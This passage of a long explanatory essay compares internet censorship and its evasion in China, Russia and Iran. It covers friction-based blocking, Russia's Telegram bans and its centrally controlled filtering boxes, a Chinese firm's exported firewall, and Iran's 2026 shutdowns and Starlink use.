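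A VPN opens every blocked site at once. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block. Most of the accounts these new users followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. At first they hardly mentioned politics in Hong Kong, but by their second day they mentioned it about as often as existing users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who had only wanted to keep looking at photographs also came across political material.

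The protests themselves are unlikely to explain the increase in Twitter sign-ups, because they had begun three days earlier without causing one, and sign-ups in Hong Kong did not jump. The block brought many people with a weak interest in politics to Twitter, and some of them kept that interest for years. Among the people who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo on Twitter when he died in July 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as ordinary sign-up figures would predict. But about six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each was only about half as likely to mention him as someone who joined in an ordinary week.

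### The first months of COVID-19

When the government locked down Wuhan in January 2020 to contain COVID-19, people had an urgent reason to look for information they had never seen, whereas Instagram users had wanted to keep something they already had. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people seeking news about the crisis were also exposed to unrelated material that could damage the government. According to The Economist's *Covid-19 inspired people to circumvent censorship in China*, the study found one VPN app still on sale in Apple's Chinese store, and its downloads rose sharply.

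Lantern, a provider of circumvention tools, reports in its summary of the paper that the number of Twitter users posting with a location in China rose at once to 1.4 times its earlier level. It later settled about 10 per cent above the earlier level, so roughly three-quarters of the increase disappeared. Twitter gained about 320,000 Chinese users because of the crisis, fewer than one in 2,000 of the more than 720 million internet users China had in 2016. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the volume of Twitter posts doubled and was still at that level 30 days later, according to Lantern.

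People confined to their homes had more time to spend online, which could explain some of this. Twitter use rose most where people moved about least, but after two weeks the lockdown no longer accounted for the increase. Boredom also does not explain well which pages people chose. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia rose from 12.8 million a day in December 2019 to a peak of 14.7 million, and Lantern notes that the increase was especially large for pages the firewall had once singled out and for pages about Chinese leaders. Those totals include readers in Taiwan and elsewhere outside the firewall. However, Lantern reports that Chang and colleagues found no similar turn to sensitive politics on Wikipedia in German, Italian, Persian or Russian, although Germany, Italy, Iran and Russia also had outbreaks. This makes it more likely that Chinese readers were catching up on what their government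 had hidden from them.

### When friction fails

Hobbs and Roberts expect a block to backfire if it is sudden, if people have no good substitute for what they lose and if the government rarely punishes evasion. China, by contrast, slowed Google's services for years after a dispute in 2010 before blocking them completely in 2014, which gave people time to drift away. Domestic apps help keep them from coming back. Batke and Edelson quote researchers who spoke to one user whose family had set up a chat on the encrypted app Signal. The user found it hard to switch apps for just three people when everything else happened on the Chinese app WeChat.

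Slowing a site down over four years, however, is useless to a government that fears a photograph of tear gas will start a protest tomorrow. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* quotes Roberts as calling crises and sudden censorship the "Achilles heel of friction". This weakness showed again during the protests against China's COVID-19 restrictions in late 2022, when many people got round the firewall to share news on Twitter and Instagram, according to Freedom House.

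The censor can then make the firewall harder to cross. VPN users began to report trouble in November 2014, less than two months after the Instagram block, and the government upgraded the firewall in January 2015, although Hobbs and Roberts could not establish that the block was the reason. A tool's popularity also gives the censor a good reason to find and block it, although Hughes assumed that a tool that worked for one person would work for a million. Batke and Edelson report that Lantern had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the beginning of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later. Small sellers like the airports last partly because each serves too few people to be worth the trouble of blocking.

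Partial control has been enough for China at the population level in most months since the firewall began. It is much less reliable in the first days of a crisis, when millions of people may suddenly want the same information and censors have not yet blocked the tools they are downloading.

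## Whether states can learn and buy the skill they lack

Wei Dai expected privacy technology to mature until no government could catch up with it. Russia is a good test of this prediction because its government has tried to block Telegram twice, in 2018 and in 2026. Telegram is a messaging app founded by the Russian entrepreneur Pavel Durov and his brother. It also has public channels, which many Russians read for news.

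### The 2018 ban

A 2016 Russian law requires internet companies to give the security services the means to decode messages. Telegram refused to hand over its encryption keys, and on 13 April 2018 Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, obtained a court order banning it. The ban took effect three days later, according to Human Rights Watch.

Roskomnadzor first told internet providers to block Telegram's own addresses. But Telegram had moved to cloud servers rented from Amazon and Google, and bne IntelliNews' *Russian internet disrupted by war with Telegram, Facebook, Amazon and Google warned* (2018) explains that the app received a new address each time a user connected. Roskomnadzor could not keep up with single addresses, so it blocked whole ranges. By early on 17 April it had blocked more than 2.5 million addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Regulator Blocks Over 2 Million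 Amazon, Google IP Addresses*. Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram* (2018), published the same day, put the total at almost 16 million. By 20 April it was close to 20 million.

The method was very blunt. Bloomberg's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia’s Service Ban* (2018) reports that 18 blocked sections of the two companies' networks contained over 15 million addresses, an average of more than 800,000 each. Telegram could easily leave a blocked section, but the other customers there could not.

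Tanya Lokshina of Human Rights Watch, who was in Moscow that weekend, recalls in *Russia's Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018) that she could not buy her child's sneakers on Amazon, her husband could not search Google for traffic news, and her airline's check-in page was down. Telegram's rival Viber had trouble with calls. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens of other disrupted services, including cinema tickets and dental scans, though Roskomnadzor denied responsibility and Meduza could not verify each case. Many users could still open Telegram throughout.

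*The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021) also describes how users themselves worked to evade the block, with tactics including proxies, VPNs, disguised traffic and hacks. It stresses that the Russian internet depended heavily on foreign infrastructure, which is why a block aimed at one app affected so many other services.

Telegram's Russian audience doubled to 30 million during the ban, according to Fortune (2020). The 30 million was Durov's own figure, and Human Rights Watch had put the starting audience nearer 10 million than the 15 million that doubling implies, but no account suggests that it shrank. Senior Kremlin officials kept using the app. In spring 2020 many regional coronavirus task forces chose it for their daily updates, and NDTV reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, admitted to reporters that "the situation de facto is different" from the court ruling.

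Roskomnadzor lifted the ban on 18 June 2020. TASS's *Russian watchdog lifts blocking of Telegram messenger* gives the official reason as Durov's stated readiness to counter terrorism and extremism. He had announced better tools for deleting extremist material, so the state may have gained something. The Independent's *Telegram* reports another reason, that several government agencies had reportedly asked for an end to the ban so that they could use the app legally. Telegram had won at the individual and population levels, and the government's dependence on the app probably helped Telegram win at the political level too.

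### A filter the providers do not control

Until then, Russian censorship had relied on the providers' own equipment. Roskomnadzor kept a list of banned sites, and each provider had to block them but could choose how. Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, in *Decentralized Control*, found that this could work on a large scale even without national chokepoints like China's. But the results varied between providers, and Russia has thousands.

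Re: Russia, a site that analyses Russian politics, says the embarrassment of 2018 led to the next seven years of construction. The most important step was the "sovereign internet" law, signed on 1 May 2019 and in force from that November. It requires providers to install filtering boxes that Roskomnadzor supplies free and controls centrally. The Russian company RDP.RU makes the boxes, which officials call TSPU, a Russian abbreviation for "technical measures to counter threats". Roya Ensafi, a computer scientist who studies censorship, said in the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019) that each box cost a few thousand dollars, which almost any government could afford.

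The boxes perform deep packet inspection. Because traffic passes through them, they can drop or alter packets as well as read them. They also sit close to the customer, so, unlike China's national firewall, they can interfere with a connection between two people in the same country.

### The slowing of Twitter

On 10 March 2021 Roskomnadzor used the boxes openly for the first time. It complained that Twitter had left 3,168 illegal posts online and announced that it would slow the site on all mobile devices and half of desktop ones, as Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021) reports.

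Russian activists and American computer scientists began measuring within hours. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte picture from Twitter. They then replayed the recording between several Russian connections and a server at their university, so Twitter's servers were not involved. The replay slowed to between 130 and 150 kilobits a second. It ran at normal speed when they flipped every bit of the recording, which kept the amount of data the same but removed anything a filter could recognise. The boxes were evidently reacting to the contents, and further tests showed that Twitter's name in the unencrypted opening message was enough to trigger the slowdown.

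At that rate the picture takes 20 to 24 seconds to arrive, compared with about a third of a second on a 10-megabit line. A public website where Russians could test their own connections collected 34,016 measurements of such slowdowns from 401 networks in ten weeks. The effect was much the same everywhere, which suggested central control.

The engineers made a bad mistake on the first day. Twitter shortens links with the address t.co, and the boxes slowed any site whose name contained that string, including microsoft.com and reddit.com. The fix took more than 24 hours. Techdirt's *Russia Ramps Up Censorship Beef With Twitter Using Deep Packet Inspection Tech* (2021) quotes an analyst at the network-monitoring firm Kentik, who saw traffic to the state telephone company, Rostelecom, fall by as much as 24 per cent that day and attributed the fall to the throttling. Nine days later a St Petersburg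 provider, OBIT, had to route traffic around the boxes for about two days to restore service.

Xue and colleagues found several ways past the boxes. A user could connect through a VPN, split the opening message into smaller pieces, or first send a packet of more than 100 random bytes, which made the box stop inspecting the connection. But the researchers thought only "power users" would know these methods. Roskomnadzor wanted to put pressure on Twitter, which did not require stopping those users. By mid-May Twitter had removed 91 per cent of the material Roskomnadzor wanted taken down, and Roskomnadzor then restored normal speed on landlines but not on mobiles.

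### Counting the boxes

A year later, the same group studied how many boxes there were and how well they worked (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues 2022, *TSPU*). They tested from home connections in Moscow, St Petersburg and Krasnoyarsk because servers rented in Russian data centres showed hardly any censorship. They randomly picked 10,000 of the site names that Roskomnadzor had added to its list since January. Rostelecom's own filter blocked 1,302 of them and OBIT's blocked 3,943, while the state's boxes blocked the same 9,655 at all three providers.

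The boxes blocked nearly all the test connections. In batches of 20,000, the share that got through ranged from zero to about 2.2 per cent, depending on the provider and the type of block. The provider that let the most through had one box on the route to the test server, while the others had at least two. If two boxes each independently miss 2 connections in 100, both will miss the same connection only 4 times in 10,000.

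Xue and colleagues counted boxes from abroad by testing how they handled packets that had been split into fragments, as networks sometimes do with large ones. Linux by default accepts up to 64 fragments of one packet, Cisco equipment 24 and Juniper equipment 250, but the Russian boxes accepted 45 and discarded the whole packet when a 46th arrived. The researchers therefore sent harmless packets in 45 fragments and then in 46, and noted which computers answered only the first kind. Of the 4,005,138 Russian addresses and ports they tried, 1,013,600 behaved this way, in 650 networks. In a comparison sample of a million American ones, 0.7 per cent did. The true Russian share was probably higher than the quarter measured, because the test could not detect boxes that receive only outgoing traffic, or those installed where Roskomnadzor recommended, behind equipment that lets many customers share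 one address.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government could therefore act much faster than in 2018. From 26 February the boxes slowed Twitter and parts of Facebook to 600 or 700 bytes a second, so slow that the picture from the earlier experiment would take about ten minutes to load. On 4 March they blocked those sites outright, and blocks on the BBC, Deutsche Welle and the exiled Russian outlet Meduza followed within days.

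They blocked QUIC less precisely than China later did. They cut off every connection that used the most common version of the protocol, rather than looking for forbidden names. This did limited damage because browsers can normally fall back on an older protocol. A few less common versions of QUIC still worked. A foreign website could also get through by arranging for the opening messages to come in an unusual order, which required no change to the user's phone.

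### The second attempt on Telegram

In August 2025 Roskomnadzor restricted voice and video calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying it wanted to stop criminals. In September a ban on advertising VPNs took effect. The government was also promoting its own alternative, Max, an app for messages, calls, payments and proving identity to state services. Sellers must install it on every new phone. Dir.bg's *Русия блокира WhatsApp в желанието си да наложи държавното приложение Max*, a Bulgarian report drawing on the BBC, says employers and schools reportedly urged or obliged public workers, teachers and students to use it. Critics say Max tracks its users and lacks strong encryption. State media deny that it is a surveillance tool.

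On 10 February 2026 the Russian government announced new restrictions on Telegram, and two days later Peskov confirmed that the government had blocked WhatsApp, which said it had more than 100 million users in Russia. Some could still connect through a VPN, but *Russia says it has blocked WhatsApp amid wider clampdown on social media* (Tanno and Chernova, 2026) reports that the authorities had by then restricted 439 VPN services. *Russian soldiers criticize Telegram slowdown as Moscow blocks WhatsApp* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Max had 55 million users.

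The state still depended on Telegram, as it had in 2020. Soldiers in Ukraine used it to arrange supplies and coordinate the mobile teams that shoot down drones, and one of them publicly asked officials to reconsider. The Loop's *Why Russia is turning against Telegram* describes how official agencies had made the app a routine channel for wartime messages. This time the government blocked it anyway. The Moscow Times' opinion piece *By Blocking Telegram, the Kremlin Is Shooting Itself in the Foot* (2026) says that Telegram has not worked without a VPN since the beginning of April, and that the block angered even long-standing supporters of the Kremlin. In 2018 the app could evade the block without its users needing another tool.

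A great many of them seem to have done so. CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026) reported that companies were spending more on Telegram advertising in June, although the competition authority considered it illegal but had not yet begun to issue fines. In October BFM.ru's *Российская аудитория WhatsApp начала расти в этом году впервые после начала блокировки* (2026) reported that Telegram's audience had grown by 26 per cent in a year. WhatsApp had a third fewer users than before the blocks, but its audience had been growing since July. Applied to WhatsApp's own figure of 100 million, that fall would leave more than 60 million Russians still using it.

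CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) attributes its count of WhatsApp users, which covers only Android phones, to one analytics firm, Digital Budget. Some of Telegram's growth may have come before April. Even so, a block that worked as intended should have caused a large drop in users within six months, and there is no sign of one. China's block on Instagram failed in a similar way. Russia had a substitute ready in Max, but Max cannot replace a Telegram channel whose author doesn't want to move to a state-backed app.

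The Anti-Corruption Foundation, the opposition group founded by Alexei Navalny, runs tools that help Russians get around censorship. It warns that censors typically find and attack a method once it becomes uniform, visible and widely used.

### The main switch

A VPN is much less useful against the mobile whitelists. Officials say the shutdowns protect cities from Ukrainian drones, which can navigate by mobile masts. But only about 40 per cent of the shutdowns recorded in May and June 2025 coincided with drone activity, according to an analysis cited in Safehouse Briefing's security newsletter *Signals to Watch* (2026).

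The same newsletter relays a Financial Times report that the domestic branch of the FSB, Russia's main security service, now holds what one source called "the main switch". Banks that failed to install the FSB's surveillance equipment were left off the whitelist, so the list also gives the service power over companies. Courts in Moscow and St Petersburg have begun to fine providers whose customers could get round the block on YouTube. In late spring President Putin ordered the prime minister and the head of the FSB to ensure that medical, information and payment services keep working during shutdowns, and to report by 1 July. The order suggests that he expects the shutdowns to continue.

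The International Press Institute, a press freedom group, reports that the authorities eased the shutdowns of early 2026 after some weeks, but that users still had serious trouble opening most websites. The mobile whitelist still does not apply to home connections.

### Buying a firewall

Russia spent years building its system with its own engineers, but a poorer government can buy one. In September 2025, after months of work, journalists and researchers published their findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. The partners included newsrooms in four countries, Amnesty International, the Tor Project and InterSecLab, a group of security researchers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

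Fang Binxing, an architect of the Great Firewall, co-founded Geedge, according to Lantern's summary of the leak. The company works closely with the MESA Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and InterSecLab concluded that foreign customers benefit from the lab's continuing research as well as the product they bought. The customers' own engineers do not have to rediscover what China's censors have learned in twenty years.

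The main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits in a provider's network. It inspects packets, slows or blocks chosen services, tracks individual mobile subscribers in real time and can cut off a region. It also actively probes suspected proxies and uses software trained to recognise types of traffic by their patterns. Lantern notes that Geedge wrote separate rules for each region it served.

*China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries* (Peymann) names Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar as customers, along with one country that the investigators could not identify. Kazakhstan was the first, in 2018. Geedge also sells its systems inside China.

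The Canadian company Sandvine supplied Pakistan's earlier filtering system. It ended its contract in 2023 under pressure from American sanctions, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), and Geedge replaced it that year, apparently reusing some of its hardware. The sanctions drove out one seller, but Pakistan kept filtering, with a system that was better at detecting circumvention tools.

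Installation of Geedge's equipment in Myanmar's networks began in the same year, two years after the army seized power. Lantern cites measurements by OONI, a project whose volunteers test their own connections. In these tests, access to the circumvention tool Psiphon in Myanmar was "highly limited" between June 2024 and March 2025. The timing is consistent with Geedge's equipment being responsible but does not prove it.

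Russia, like China, is a supplier. A slide from a talk by Ramesh and colleagues cites a 2019 report that 28 countries had imported Russian methods or equipment for controlling information. Some components come from democracies. The Geedge documents mention a product of the French company Thales, which told reporters that it had "nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's system.

The leak may help developers of evasion tools, who can now study some of the software they are trying to defeat. It contains 572 gibibytes of documents, source code and finished programs. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted almost 7 million site names from the leak and compared them with the lists researchers normally use to test for censorship. Developers have more reason to study a company's product when it is sold to several governments.

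### Force, skill or both

Russia's progress since 2018 could be a victory of physical power over cleverness. Providers installed the boxes because the law required it, and nobody outside Russia could remove them. Kuznetsov (2025), in *Russian Internet Infrastructure In The Age Of Digital Sovereignty And Infrastructural Coercion*, argues that before March 2022 the state relied largely on uncertainty, which led people to censor themselves, and that the invasion of Ukraine changed this. Whitelists fit the physical-power explanation well, because the operator doesn't need to recognise disguised traffic.

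But the government already had power over the providers in 2018, so a lack of it cannot explain why the first ban failed. Providers obeyed the order and blocked millions of addresses, and Telegram kept working because Roskomnadzor had no good way to separate its traffic from everyone else's. The Rostelecom figures also suggest that power over providers was not enough. The company was legally required to block all 10,000 names in the sample, but its own filter caught 13 per cent, while the state's boxes on its lines caught 97 per cent. Rostelecom may have been slow to update its list, but central updating was part of what the state's engineers had built.

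The record up to 2022 therefore fits better with a state that used its power over providers to deploy what its own clever engineers had built. The state needed both the engineers and the legal force. Without that force, good engineers could have designed the same box, but OBIT could have left it unplugged after the failures of March 2021. The free copying of software, which Hughes expected to favour evaders, also helps the state, which can order thousands of companies to use the copies. The developer of an evasion tool has to find willing users while the censor looks for the tool.

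By its second attempt on Telegram, in 2026, the government had better engineering, but it was also fighting a war and would accept damage that had embarrassed it in 2018, including days without mobile internet in the capital. Some of the difference between the two attempts would probably have appeared even with the old equipment. The second attempt has still not driven most users away, so the boxes have given the state much better tools but not control over what people do with a VPN.

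The state's engineers can also leave. Durov has argued that the restrictions are driving large numbers of Russian programmers abroad. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the people who could build a good domestic messenger or a better filter have skills that foreign employers want. If enough of them leave, the government may have to buy from a company like Geedge, as Pakistan did, and rely on Chinese engineers to keep its filters up to date.

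## What survives when the state cuts the connection: Iran

May did not think any country could afford to disconnect itself from the network. Most evasion tools fail if a country does disconnect. Iran's government stopped nearly all internet traffic across the country's border twice in 2026, the second time for almost three months.

### How Iran cuts itself off

Most of Iran's international internet traffic passes through one state body, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* describes one other gateway, which belongs to a research institute and mainly serves universities. The state censors that gateway too. The government controls all the major telecommunications companies in one way or another, so it can order a shutdown by contacting a handful of organisations.

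Iran's Supreme National Security Council ordered the January 2026 shutdown, according to *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), a report by Filterwatch, which monitors the Iranian internet. The authorities also removed the head of the mobile operator Irancell. Public reports suggested that he had resisted the shutdown, but industry insiders said he had disagreed only about the technical method. His replacement has close ties to the defence ministry.

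TIC can cut the connection in two ways. It can withdraw its routing announcements, which makes the country unreachable, as Egypt was in January 2011. Or it can leave the announcements in place and silently discard packets at the gateway. Madory (2026), in *Internet and Airstrikes*, explains that Iran now prefers to discard packets because leaving the announcements in place lets the government connect chosen users and block everyone else.

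*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that the share of Iran's address blocks visible to foreign networks fell from 85 per cent to 55 per cent during the 2019 shutdown. In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, the share stayed between 80 and 88 per cent, so monitoring only the announcements of address blocks would not have detected those shutdowns.

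Iran has also spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, which connects Iranians to Iranian services without sending traffic across the border. It can keep online banking, government offices and the ride-hailing app Snapp running while the gateway is closed. Iran can therefore keep much of what its economy needs every day and cut off the rest of the network, whereas May assumed that a country had to keep or lose the network as a whole.

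Some people keep their foreign connection too. Officials and government supporters have "white SIM cards", which the filters exempt. Merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce can apply for access if they prove their identity in person, register a fixed address and sign a pledge of good conduct. *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson saying in March that access was going to those who could "carry the voice of the government further".

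### From 2019 to 2026

With each crisis, Iran has changed how it shuts down the internet. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by a Georgia Tech team that monitors outages worldwide, describes the first four of these shutdowns.

| Shutdown | Occasion | Length | What the state cut | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Fuel-price protests | 5 to 7 days | Most foreign connections | The domestic network, for most people |
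| Autumn 2022 | Protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in custody | About 100 hours, spread over two weeks of nights | Mobile networks | Home connections |
| June 2025 | War with Israel | 2.5 days to two weeks | About 90 per cent of foreign traffic | The domestic network, approved foreign services and some VPNs |
| January 2026 | Nationwide protests | 19 days, the first ten near-total | Foreign connections and, at first, domestic ones | Almost nothing at first |
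| February to May 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | 87 days | About 99 per cent of foreign connections | The domestic network and exempted users |

Reported lengths for the June 2025 shutdown vary widely, presumably because some sources count only the hours of near-total disconnection and others include the heavy filtering before and after. The 2019 shutdown was clumsily engineered, with providers disconnecting at different times and in different ways. In January 2026 the state telephone company, the commercial providers and the mobile networks each lost between 94 and 99 per cent of their visible computers, which suggests that the shutdown was controlled centrally.

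*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* reports that in June 2025, people skilled at evading state controls and their supporters abroad kept millions of Iranians partly connected to the outside world. They could disguise their traffic as part of the foreign traffic still crossing the gateway, but six months later this was no longer possible.

### The January cut

Protests over the economy began on 28 December 2025. For the first eleven days the government slowed or cut service locally, for example around Tehran's Grand Bazaar and near universities. VPN apps showed as connected but carried hardly any data.

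On 8 January 2026 TIC withdrew nearly all its announcements for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Filterwatch thinks TIC did this to push traffic onto the older system, which Iran's filters can inspect more easily. IPv6 carried less than 1 per cent of the traffic entering Iran, so few people would have noticed. Nearly five hours later, at about 8 p.m. local time, the rest of the traffic began to fall, and by 10.15 p.m. it was close to zero.

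This time the government also cut the domestic network, text messages, landlines and even the white SIM cards. Filterwatch concludes that the government had put secrecy ahead of the economy. Project Ainita, another group that follows Iran's internet, told IODA that the shutdown looked rushed. Haste may explain the loss of the white SIM cards, since the government had little reason to silence its own supporters. Meanwhile, security forces were killing protesters. Global Voices' *Reporting when the internet goes dark* (2026) gives death toll estimates ranging from the official 3,000 to 30,000.

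Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, domestic services on the 17th and Google's search page on the 18th. Cloudflare (2026), which handles traffic for many of the world's websites, saw brief recoveries on 21 and 25 January and a lasting one from the 27th. On 12 February, traffic was still at only 59 per cent of its level before the shutdown, and hardly anyone was using YouTube.

Evasion tools recovered along with the connection. Madory reports that Psiphon, which routes traffic through a changing set of servers, reached more than four million daily users during this period. Volunteers' tests in Iran still showed it as blocked, so presumably many users were getting through by routes the tests did not cover.

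### The wartime cut

American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began on 28 February, and within hours most of the country's foreign traffic had stopped. The monitoring group NetBlocks put connectivity at 4 per cent of normal that day and about 1 per cent a day later. On 18 March, the worst day that Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka recorded, about 4,000 Iranian computers responded to a worldwide scan, compared with about 800,000 in early January.

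The government left more exceptions in place than in January and added others. Mobile operators began selling "Internet Pro", an unfiltered service for approved customers. Heywood and Martins (2026), in *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured*, found that the number of separate Iranian networks they could reach fell from 489 to 72 in early March and recovered to 218 by mid-April. The largest home internet provider was still at 0.3 per cent of its normal size, while Shiraz University was at 135 per cent.

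Heywood and Martins also list the cloud company Arvan among the networks that stayed up, and link its survival to the government's scheme of privileged access. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced Arvan's routes and found that its traffic ran through foreign networks and never passed the gateway, so some of what looked like privileged access came from a mistake about where the computers were.

Some people with permission to go online shared their connection with others. Traffic dropped on 15 March, reportedly because the government was cracking down on these exempted users. Each exemption gives other people a possible way around the shutdown, but the state can trace it to a customer whose name it already has.

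On 26 May Iran's vice president announced that access was returning. Traffic that day peaked at 40 per cent of the year's highest level, and 92 per cent of web requests came from Tehran. Filterwatch (2026) reports that one monitoring service soon put the network's capacity at 86 per cent of normal, while Kentik measured actual traffic at only 60 per cent by 28 May. Traffic is the better guide to what people could do, because a network with working equipment can still discard most of what its users send.

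### One blackout or two

Monitoring data show two separate blackouts. By the week of 26 January, the number of reachable Iranian addresses was within a few per cent of normal, and it stayed there for four weeks before collapsing again. Cloudflare also counts two national shutdowns. Some accounts instead describe a single blackout lasting for months. Cybernews' *Iran claims it knocked Starlink offline, warns satellites are now military targets* (2026), for example, places the January protests within one. Service between the two shutdowns was slow and heavily filtered, so an Iranian who mainly wanted to use YouTube might reasonably regard the whole period as a single blackout.

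Published figures for the length of the wartime shutdown range from 86 to 88 days, largely because they count differently. The shutdown ran from 28 February to 26 May, which is 87 days, or 88 if both end dates count. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka give 86 because their daily scans did not show the full collapse until 1 March.

A careless reader could have made a much more serious mistake with the same scans. After each shutdown, the number of Iranian computers that seemed to answer rose to about 3.3 million, more than three times the pre-January figure. Most of these computers did not exist, because a machine at the gateway was sending forged replies, even for addresses that can never belong to a computer.

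### What it cost

Filterwatch gives only one daily figure for the economic damage, 5 trillion tomans, from reports in January. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) converts 12 trillion tomans to $54.5 million, and at that rate Iran was losing about $23 million a day. The same daily loss over the 87 days of the wartime shutdown would have totaled about $2 billion. This total is little better than a guess, because the domestic network was also down for part of January, which would have raised the cost, and because it is hard to separate the shutdown's damage from bomb damage during the war.

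The loss comes to about 25 cents a day for each of Iran's 90 million people, which may help explain how the government could bear it for so long. But the loss fell very unevenly. The communications minister acknowledged that around 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy, and if they bore all of the loss, each lost more than $2 a day. Mozilla's *Growing darkness* (2026) reports that the wartime shutdown also blocked international transactions.

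May's prediction, as he made it, has therefore failed. Iran's government cut its people off for weeks and, despite the damage, was still in power in October 2026, though the shutdown may not be why it survived. But the damage did influence what the government did. Filterwatch lists it among the pressures that led the authorities to restore selected services after about ten days in January, and by the time of the war they had exceptions ready for many of the people whose work mattered most to them. May was right that a modern state needs a network, but he did not foresee that the state could limit who used it.

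### Messages without the gateway

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* reports that no evasion technique that relied on an ordinary Iranian connection could work during the shutdown. Filterwatch heard of minor exceptions. A few proxies still connected, and people shared their settings, sometimes in the comments under articles on state-approved news sites.

Once the domestic network was running again, Iranians could reach one another. Volunteers set up servers inside the country for a decentralised messaging app. Filterwatch says the app served hundreds of thousands of people. It gave them an alternative to the domestic messengers that the state can monitor, but they could not use it to send a film abroad, for example to a newspaper in London.

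Other apps used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in every phone. One phone passes a message to another nearby, which carries it until it comes within range of a third, so in a crowded city a message can travel a long way without any network. Noghteha, an Iranian app that works this way, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. The country was offline for most of that time, so many of the downloads probably took place before the cut or abroad. Noghteha is based on Bitchat, a program in which researchers had found serious security flaws. Noghteha's developers have not published its code, so protesters whose lives could depend on the app had very little evidence that it was secure.

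People near the border tried to connect to mobile masts in neighbouring countries, and some crossed illegally to send photographs and videos. Those who could find a working VPN during the war paid 5 to 20 times the price of ordinary data, according to speakers at an April 2026 panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Internet Shutdowns Becoming Routine for Authoritarian Regimes, Panel Says* (2026). One user later recalled switching the VPN on for a minute, loading as many posts as possible and switching it off to save their data allowance.

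A few determined people did stay in touch. Mehdi Mahmoudian, an activist who has spent nine years in Iranian prisons, told an interviewer that the loss of access had effectively stopped him from verifying or sharing testimony. He gave the interview over WhatsApp from Iran in early March, so he had evidently found a way to get online.

### Why Starlink gets past the gateways

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the hardest test of the view that whoever owns the wires controls the network. A Starlink terminal, a flat dish with a Wi-Fi router, exchanges signals directly with satellites in low orbit, so the traffic bypasses TIC. Iran has not licensed the service, but a customer can buy a terminal in a country that has, smuggle it in and turn on roaming.

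Ahmad Ahmadian, whose organisation Holistic Resilience has helped Iranians access Starlink, estimates that the country has 50,000 terminals, according to The Straits Times' *How Starlink is helping Iranians evade wartime internet blackout* (2026). That is one for every 1,800 people. Owners often share the Wi-Fi with neighbours, but even if each terminal had served 20 people, only about 1 per cent of Iranians would have been online.

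The terminals mattered more than this number suggests, because a single connection is enough to publish a video of a shooting. In *What Iran's Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink*, an essay otherwise sceptical of the service, van der Geest (2026) says that Starlink played a critical role in getting evidence of abuses out of Iran. It worked for individuals, for whom every other tool had nearly failed.

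### How the state fought back

The police can't reach the satellites, but they can reach the terminal and its owner. The state can also jam the signal by broadcasting radio noise on the frequencies the terminal uses. The terminal needs GPS to work out where it is and aim at the right satellite, so broadcasting false GPS signals can make it miscalculate its position.

Engineers measure the effect of the interference as packet loss, the share of packets that never arrive. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, the organisation behind Filterwatch, said the interference disrupted about 30 per cent of Starlink's traffic in its early hours and more than 80 per cent by about 10 p.m. CircleID's *Why Starlink is Failing to Pierce Iran's Total Internet Blackout* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that SpaceX's software updates reduced packet loss in places such as Tehran from 35 to 10 per cent, but doesn't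 say who measured this.

A terminal that loses 80 per cent of its packets has to send each one five times on average before it arrives. At 35 per cent it needs about 1.5 attempts, and at 10 per cent about 1.1. Heavy loss slows a connection even further because most software responds by sending less. A short film can still get through if the sender is willing to wait, but a video call won't work. The update is a clear example of cleverness countering physical power, because engineers thousands of miles away partly reversed the effect of military jamming without touching the dishes.

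Software cannot hide the dish, which needs a clear view of the sky, and the government has flown drones over rooftops to look for terminals. A terminal in use also emits a signal that a government can track with enough effort, Madory told CNN in an interview relayed by Fakti.bg's *Iranian authorities may be jamming Starlink terminals*. Jamming probably makes tracking easier because it slows uploads, so an owner may have to transmit for an hour to send one film.

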